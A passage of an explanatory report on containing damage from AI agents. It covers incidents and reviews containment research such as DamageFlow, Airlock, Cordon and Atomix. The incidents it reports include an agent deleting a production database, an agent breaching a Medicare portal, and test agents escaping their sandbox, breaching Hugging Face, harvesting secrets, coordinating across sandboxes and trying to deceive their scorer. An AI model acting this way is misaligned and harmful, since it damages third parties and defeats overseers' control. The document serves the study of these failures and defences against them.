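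Unlike a rate limit, a delay can reduce the harm done by a single action, but only if somebody notices in time. A missing live database is hard to overlook, but the loss of an archive may go unnoticed for weeks. If an agent deletes an archive at six on a Friday evening, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday evening, before anybody returns to work. A seven-day delay would cover an ordinary weekend. The agent's credential must also not allow it to shorten or cancel the delay.

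The delay also has to apply to every way of deleting data. In a support thread titled *Postgress volume lost*, about a deletion on 13 April, Railway's staff told another customer that the 48-hour period covered only deletions made through the website. Railway's documentation described deletions by program as permanent. Agents often delete data by the same route, though the distinction may have made sense when programs mostly ran scripts that engineers had written in advance. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the delay to deletions by program.

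Even now, delaying the deletion of a volume doesn't protect the records inside it. In another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had accidentally deleted part of a database by running a command inside it. The customer asked for the same kind of recovery PocketOS had received. According to the reply, the cases were very different because PocketOS's agent had deleted the whole volume, an event at the level of Railway's infrastructure. An agent with a database password could likewise erase every reservation and leave the volume in place.

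Separate backups protect against both kinds of deletion. If PocketOS had kept nightly copies with another company, where the agent couldn't access them, it would have lost at most a day of bookings and could have begun restoring the rest without waiting for Railway. An operator can set up such backups without the provider's help, but only the provider can delay deletions.

Keeping the backup with a different company matters. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud mistakenly deleted the systems of a $124 billion Australian fund. Copies in another region didn't protect the fund, but a backup with another provider did. An update to the article adds that Google Cloud blocked Railway's account on 20 May 2026, taking Railway offline. The block came less than four weeks after the PocketOS deletion, and a customer whose only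 backups were at Railway presumably could not have reached them while it lasted.

PocketOS's agent deleted the database while trying to fix something else, and Kiro may have done much the same. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects worse incidents once companies let agents respond to outages. He predicts that an agent will eventually face a problem it can't solve and make it worse, and that engineers will then have to deal with both the original fault and the agent's changes, perhaps while the agent keeps making more. His prediction suggests that engineers who take over from a repair agent should first revoke its permission to change anything.

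### The Medicare portal

Unlike the PocketOS agent, which used a token that its operator had created, OpenAI's agent had no login for the Australian government system it entered in June 2026. OpenAI's researchers had asked it to study public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

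Early on 19 June the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and had created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or credentials, deleted data or kept access.

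*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the portal held non-sensitive information and that the government had found no sign of a wider compromise of the agency's network. The agency therefore seems to have limited the damage through what it kept in the portal, whether or not anybody had planned this as a safeguard. OpenAI's email lists things the agent didn't do but doesn't identify any control that prevented them.

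Many limits designed for agents don't apply to this case. A narrower token or a spending cap restricts access that somebody has granted, and Services Australia had granted none. A list of approved websites might not have helped either, because a government statistics portal is an obvious place to research public spending.

The institute's defences held, but the agent simply moved on to another target. An operator whose agent can try many systems is therefore exposed to the weakest of them. Suppose each of 20 systems has an independent 1% chance of containing a flaw that the agent could find and use. The chance that at least one of them does is

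1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

Nobody noticed the breach for weeks. OpenAI reviewed billions of past training and test runs and had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company emailed Services Australia 29 days later, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff opened the message almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September, 88 days after the breach.

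The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident unacceptable and criticised the delay and how OpenAI reported it. The basic facts are less disputed, but much of what is known about the agent's actions comes from OpenAI's own review. The headline of *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) describes three other government systems as potentially compromised, but this doesn't establish that the agent entered them.

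The delay did little measurable harm because the data were not sensitive and the agent apparently didn't return. If the agent had kept its access, it could have gone on reading files for almost three months. The agency didn't know about the agent, so it couldn't ask OpenAI to stop it.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The test environment gave them no direct internet access, but they got out.

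Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's technical report, states that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They also accessed credentials and internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents tampered with its public models and datasets.

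Hugging Face itself stopped the intrusion. Its monitoring software, which uses AI to sort security warnings, detected the activity. Its staff then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so the staff used an openly available model on Hugging Face's own machines instead. A company that expects to rely on AI in an emergency should therefore test beforehand whether its model will accept requests like these.

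OpenAI, which operated the agents, learned of their role in the breach only after Hugging Face had announced it. The agents first used Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start stopping the tests, and on 20 July it connected its agents to the breach.

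Hugging Face could remove the agents from its servers but couldn't switch them off. They were still active in OpenAI's research systems on 19 July, when they gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud. In all, they read 956 stored secrets there. OpenAI (2026) also found that they had used an account on each of four other public services during the incident. Each service could block only its own account, while OpenAI could have stopped every agent at once if it had known what they were doing.

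OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. In late May an internal team saw an agent use the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents moving through the network, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the company investigated a related outage, rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing. An alert limits damage only if somebody acts on it, which is presumably why OpenAI has since set its 30-minute deadline for pausing runs.

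OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably too optimistic as a guide to the next incident, because OpenAI tuned its monitoring during the investigation to recognise the behaviour it had just found. A different kind of misbehaviour might be harder to detect.

The case also shows how agents meant to be separate can fail together. OpenAI had meant many of them to work alone, each in its own sandbox, much as cells are meant to run independently, but they exchanged messages through a shared internal service. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents that did so, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some others read the messages and refused to take part. Once one agent had found a way into a system, hundreds could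 use it, so the separate sandboxes did little to limit the damage.

The agents collected credentials from Hugging Face's servers in four regions, so regional boundaries gave less protection here than they seem to have given Amazon. Dividing a service by region contains a single mistaken deletion fairly well, but it is much less effective against an agent seeking more access.

### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

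Human attackers can misuse an agent's access without the agent doing anything wrong. Drift, Salesloft's sales chat agent, held tokens for its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where companies store records about their own clients. In August 2025, attackers stole tokens and used them to copy data from hundreds of these accounts.

Salesforce's separation between tenants didn't stop the theft, because each token was valid for the account it opened. Salesloft and Salesforce ended the theft through these tokens by revoking them. This worked well because it cut off every customer's connection at once, but it couldn't recover the data already copied. Customers then had to search their records for passwords and keys that the attackers might have seen, and replace them.

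Unlike in the Medicare case, somebody could have narrowed the grants here. If a customer had let Drift read only the records it needed for its chats, a thief with the token could have copied only those. Salesforce could also have capped how many records each connection exported in a day. But neither step would have protected the other customers, and the theft was so large because one vendor held tokens for all of them.

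### What incident reports can't show

These cases don't show how often agents cause damage. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents did harm without an attacker. Cyera sells security software, including a product for monitoring agents, so its count is best treated as a list of leads to check. Even if every case is genuine, calculating a rate also requires the number of tasks that agents performed. The 188 cases would amount to about one in 5,300 tasks if agents had performed a million, or about one in 5.3 million if they had performed a billion.

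A run of reports does not prove that incidents are becoming more common. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists several disclosures in the weeks after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, one of which had gone undetected for months. Meta and the UK AI Security Institute also reported incidents, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was found to have left its test environment. Agents may well have caused more incidents that summer, but developers also had a new reason to search their records and publish what they found. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach through such a search.

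The damage that people notice is also unrepresentative. A deleted database stops a business within minutes, but people may never trace a wrong delivery date in a customer's calendar to an agent. As with cloud outages, incidents in which limits worked are probably the least likely to become public. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, according to Leib, but a small firm that restored its files from a backup would have had little reason to write one.

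Several of these cases also come from unusual conditions. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face had very hard tasks, a lot of computing power and fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. In later tests, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. The incident is therefore much better evidence of what a capable model can do when its containment fails than of what an office assistant is likely to do in ordinary use.

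Early accounts are often wrong or incomplete. Crane believed for more than a day that his data might be gone for good. OpenAI first said its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. Five weeks later, METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and had mainly been trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could deceive it.

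Databases and news stories can preserve such gaps. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, dates from the day before OpenAI came forward, and its summary doesn't identify the operator. Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026) wrongly states that Anthropic operates Cursor. Anyone who used these sources to count incidents by company would get the wrong totals.

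Even careful investigations depend on what a company is willing to share. METR and Redwood Research worked from about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI provided, and OpenAI asked them to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July. Forlini notes that OpenAI's own report left out the prompt it gave the agents. In the Kiro case, outsiders have only anonymous sources and a company statement, so they can't tell whether the engineer approved the agent's action or had turned off the approval step.

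Reports are most reliable where parties with opposing interests agree. Crane and Railway disputed almost everything about who was to blame, but both confirmed that a single request with a valid token deleted the database. This shows that such a deletion was possible and gives any operator a reason to check its own tokens. Nobody could estimate how often agents misuse tokens unless AI developers published both the number of runs they searched and the number of incidents they found. OpenAI has searched billions of runs and could do this for its own test agents.

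## Experiments that measure damage from agents

An experimenter can measure how much damage a limit prevents by running the same fault with and without it and comparing the results. An incident report can't establish this, because nobody knows what the agent would have done without the limit.

### Scoring the damage

*What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, introduces DamageFlow, a benchmark that measures what an agent damages when it is attacked. Many security tests record only whether the attack succeeded. DamageFlow's agents work in sandboxed versions of a mail service, a document store, a code repository and a registry of MCP tools. The attacks include instructions hidden in documents, tampered tools and harmful instructions that one agent relays to another.

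After a run, a program compares the state of each system with its state beforehand and picks out the changes that nobody authorised, without relying on the agent's account of what it did. The Blast Radius Score then rates these changes on how sensitive the resource is, how much the action altered, how far the effects spread and how much recovery costs. An ordinary test counts one successful attack whether a hidden instruction makes the workshop's assistant save a misleading draft or send the customer list to a stranger. The owner can delete the draft in seconds, but the leak would rate highly on all four criteria.

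In a pilot with 80 scenarios, attacks succeeded 20% of the time against each of two agents, but the agents' damage scores differed by a factor of 89. That factor depends on the weights the benchmark assigns to different kinds of harm, so it doesn't mean 89 times as much money or as many victims. Since 20% of 80 is only 16, a few severe cases may also account for most of the gap. But an operator who compared only the success rates would have judged the two agents equally safe.

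The paper also tests BlastGuard, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. BlastGuard works out from the user's request which permissions the task needs and tracks information from untrusted sources. Before a call can change anything, BlastGuard does a trial run and checks the call against its rules. In the pilot, it reduced unauthorised damage and kept 87.5% of the agents' usefulness on ordinary tasks. BlastGuard also scores the damage that blocked calls would have done, but this figure is less certain because a blocked agent might try something else.

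*Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) supports the distinction between frequency and severity with a simpler scale, from a blocked attack to control of the host computer. It reports 150 hijacking attempts on each of four open-source data-analysis agents. Most attempts on DataInterpreter achieved nothing, yet that agent had the largest share of attempts that reached the host. A sandbox kept every attempt on DB-GPT from reaching the host.

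### Holding back what bad data has reached

Damage also spreads when one agent uses another's faulty output. *Airlock* describes a system for stopping that spread partway. On each computer, a supervising program handles all the agents' messages, files and outside actions, and records what each agent has read. A coordinator combines the records into a graph. When an alert identifies a bad output, the coordinator follows the graph forward and marks every agent that read the output, then every agent that later read something from a marked agent. In the workshop, an agent that planned deliveries around 400 boards would be marked, while one that chased unpaid invoices would not.

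Airlock can then respond in two ways. A "full quarantine" pauses every marked agent and holds its outputs and actions. An "optimized cut" looks for the cheapest set of switches that separates the bad data from all protected actions, such as commands to devices. A switch might pause an agent or withdraw one permission, and its cost is an estimate of the healthy work it would stop. The coordinator counts on a switch only if

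*t* + *β* + *L* < *d*

where *t* is the current time, *β* a planning allowance, *L* the time the command needs to take effect and *d* the earliest moment the harmful action could happen. With the usual settings of 0.05 seconds for *β* and 0.4 for *L*, a switch doesn't count against an action that could happen within 0.45 seconds.

In the most realistic test, agents on three computers controlled real lamps as they prepared meeting rooms from a shared calendar. The experimenters had corrupted one booking. In 20 runs without containment, using four models, the agents issued 75 wrong lamp commands and announcements after the alert. With either of Airlock's responses they issued none, and the median time to secure containment ranged from 0.16 to 0.55 seconds across models and faults. When the fault affected all the meeting rooms, the quarantine also stopped an assistant from answering any of six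 questions about the day's schedule. With the cut, which withdrew only the permissions for protected actions, the assistant answered five correctly.

A larger experiment, using scripted workers instead of language models, compared Airlock with the controls in A2A (Google's standard for communication between agents) and LangGraph (a popular framework for building them).

| Control | Runs with no harmful action after the alert | Healthy work kept without redoing it (median) |
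|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, cancel every agent | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph, return to an earlier checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, optimized cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Stopping every agent prevented as much harm as Airlock did, so Airlock's advantage is the healthy work it saves. That matters to a company with hundreds of agents, but the furniture workshop could stop everything and lose only an afternoon's work. Returning agents to a checkpoint carries a different risk because they repeat what they did after it. In the LangGraph runs, they repeated 25 outside actions. Repeating an action can be harmless, as with switching on a lamp, but a timber supplier might deliver a repeated order twice.

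Airlock added little delay overall. Whole workflows took between 8.5% less and 8.5% more time than under A2A.

These results include only harm done after the alert. In a typical test with a late alert, the agents had already issued seven wrong lamp commands, and 13 more were still preventable. Hardly any of the preventable commands were waiting in a queue, because the agents hadn't yet reached the point of issuing them. Cancelling pending actions would therefore have prevented very few, which is a good reason to trace which agents have read the bad data.

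In the main comparisons, the experimenters also supplied a correct alert that named the source of the fault. When the alert named only a symptom and containment started from that symptom, harmful actions got through in a quarter of 36 runs. With 63 agents, the coordinator received records tens of seconds late, and only one of 22 runs was free of harmful actions after the alert. Airlock's design assumes that agents don't try to evade it, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would contain agents like those that broke into Hugging Face.

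### Undoing actions and delaying them

Airlock doesn't reverse actions that have already taken effect. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal to combine undo with limits on damage, so that people could review an agent's results instead of approving each step. For every action, the software looks for a reversing action in a developer's list or asks a language model to write one. For files and databases, it can test the pair on a copy first, or use version control and database transactions, which are more dependable. Where undo is impossible, the software limits which logins the agent can use, so a request to send a Slack message doesn't give it access to the user's bank account.

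Patil and colleagues recognised that undoing an action depends on access. Someone with full control of a database can restore it, but a Gmail user can't recall a message sent a while ago. Waghmare and Sufi turn this into three conditions for exact restoration in *Can You Undo It?* (2026). Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent undoing the action must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. An email to a customer fails the third condition as soon as the customer reads it.

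Two researchers classified 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. Of the 203 tools that do more than read data, they labelled 115 (57%) irreversible. These labels are provisional. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI assistance, only 75 stayed the same, and most of the others were changed to show that the tool's actions were harder to undo.

The experiments also show that a rollback can itself do damage. In one, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved file removed the agent's mistake but erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. Merging the changes preserved that work, but when both edits were on the same line, a person had to resolve the conflict. Similarly, if the workshop restored Monday's calendar on Wednesday, it would lose every appointment made on Tuesday.

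In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), software rather than the model plans the rollback. The software logs each action and runs the prescribed remedies in reverse order. On complex problems, this used text about 1.5 to 8 times as efficiently as having a model work out the recovery, but each action still needs a remedy that works.

Other researchers delay actions so that there is less to undo. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent change a shadow copy of its files and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. The software checks the whole task before it releases anything, because steps that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows in testing, compared with 14 for checks modelled on existing defences. The researchers built those workflows around the failures Cordon is meant to catch, so a perfect score is unlikely in ordinary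 use.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) holds back irreversible actions and some local changes, but lets reversible outside actions go ahead. An agent booking a trip can reserve a hotel at once, because the software can cancel the reservation, but the confirmation email waits until every booking has succeeded. In a test of this rule, all 500 valid emails went out and none of the 500 invalid ones did. The result depends on someone having classified email as irreversible.

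Another experiment made 30% of tool calls fail on a customer-service benchmark. Atomix finished 57% of tasks without leftover damage, while six other methods managed 0–7%. Returning to a checkpoint did about as well as Atomix, at 53%, though it can't undo a sent email.

Delaying an action works best when it is the last step of a task. While an email is held, Atomix gives the agent a placeholder reply, which is enough if nothing else depends on the real one. The workshop's assistant can't tell customers their new delivery dates until the timber supplier has accepted the order and given a date, so it has to place the order before anyone can check the whole task.

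### What the experimenters controlled

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers controlled every system the agent could change, so they could inspect each system's state and put a gate in front of each outward action. Such control is common in the field. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 benchmarks and found that most rely on sandboxed environments, and that the realism of the environment systematically affects how safe agents appear.

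Ownership can even be built into the definition of damage. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) predicts the blast radius of a proposed repair *a* as

*B*(*a*) = Σ *w*(*s*) × *p*(*s* | *a*)

The sum covers every service *s* within three steps of the one being repaired. *w* is the service's share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and *p* is the probability, estimated by simulation, that the repair degrades it. A company can calculate this for its own services, but the workshop can't because it has no map of the supplier's systems, no traffic figures and nothing to simulate.

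Some of the results would still hold without ownership, as the following table sets out.

| Result | If another company owns the system |
|---|---|
| Equal attack success can hide very unequal damage | Still true, but the operator may be unable to measure the damage |
| Atomix released no invalid email | Holds if the agent has no other way to send mail |
| Airlock allowed no harmful action after the alert | Holds for actions that pass through the operator's gateway |
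| Researchers restored files and database tables | Fails unless the other company offers a way to undo the change |

The delays carry over best because the operator can run the outbox itself. Airlock's tracing works only up to the gateway. If the supplier's warehouse software reads the order for 400 boards and a carrier reserves a lorry, neither event appears in the workshop's graph, and the workshop can't pause either company's software.

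Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that no software above the tools can guarantee that actions across different outside services succeed or fail together. If a payment goes through and the order then fails, the workshop has to ask for a refund.

### A test with separate owners

An experiment to measure how much protection depends on ownership would have to vary only ownership. *Agent-Diff* (2026) offers a starting point, with 224 tasks in self-contained copies of business services for messaging, scheduling, files and project management. It scores agents by comparing the services' states before and after each task. Researchers could add a shop and a payment service, then hand each service to a separate organisation, which would set its own permissions, spending caps and cancellation rules as it would for ordinary customers. Invented customers and play money would prevent real harm.

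In half of the runs, the agent's operator would have an owner's powers over every service. In the other half, it would have only a customer's login and could not see the database or reset anything. Within each half, the researchers would switch the operator's containment on or off at random and introduce the same faults, such as a misread quantity or a hidden instruction. They should leave open some ordinary alternative routes, such as the email address of the shop's sales desk, because a real agent would have them. Separate runs without the services' own caps would show how much those caps contribute.

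Each organisation would keep a record of every change and give it only to independent referees. The operator would have to notice the fault by itself, unlike in the main Airlock tests. The referees would measure the harm a week later, after the operator had tried whatever refunds and cancellations a customer can get, and would include harm to third parties. For each half, the share of harm that containment prevents is

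*P* = 1 − (average harm with containment ÷ average harm without it)

Suppose the average loss without containment is $10,000 in both halves. If containment reduces it to $500 for an owner and $4,000 for a customer, *P* is 95% for the owner and 60% for the customer, so a little under two thirds of the protection carries over to the customer.

The test would need many runs, because rare losses may matter most. If 300 runs with faults produced no serious loss, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, because seeing no events in *n* trials rules out only rates above roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The organisations that volunteered would probably have better limits and quicker support staff than most, so the share that carried over might be smaller at an ordinary timber supplier.
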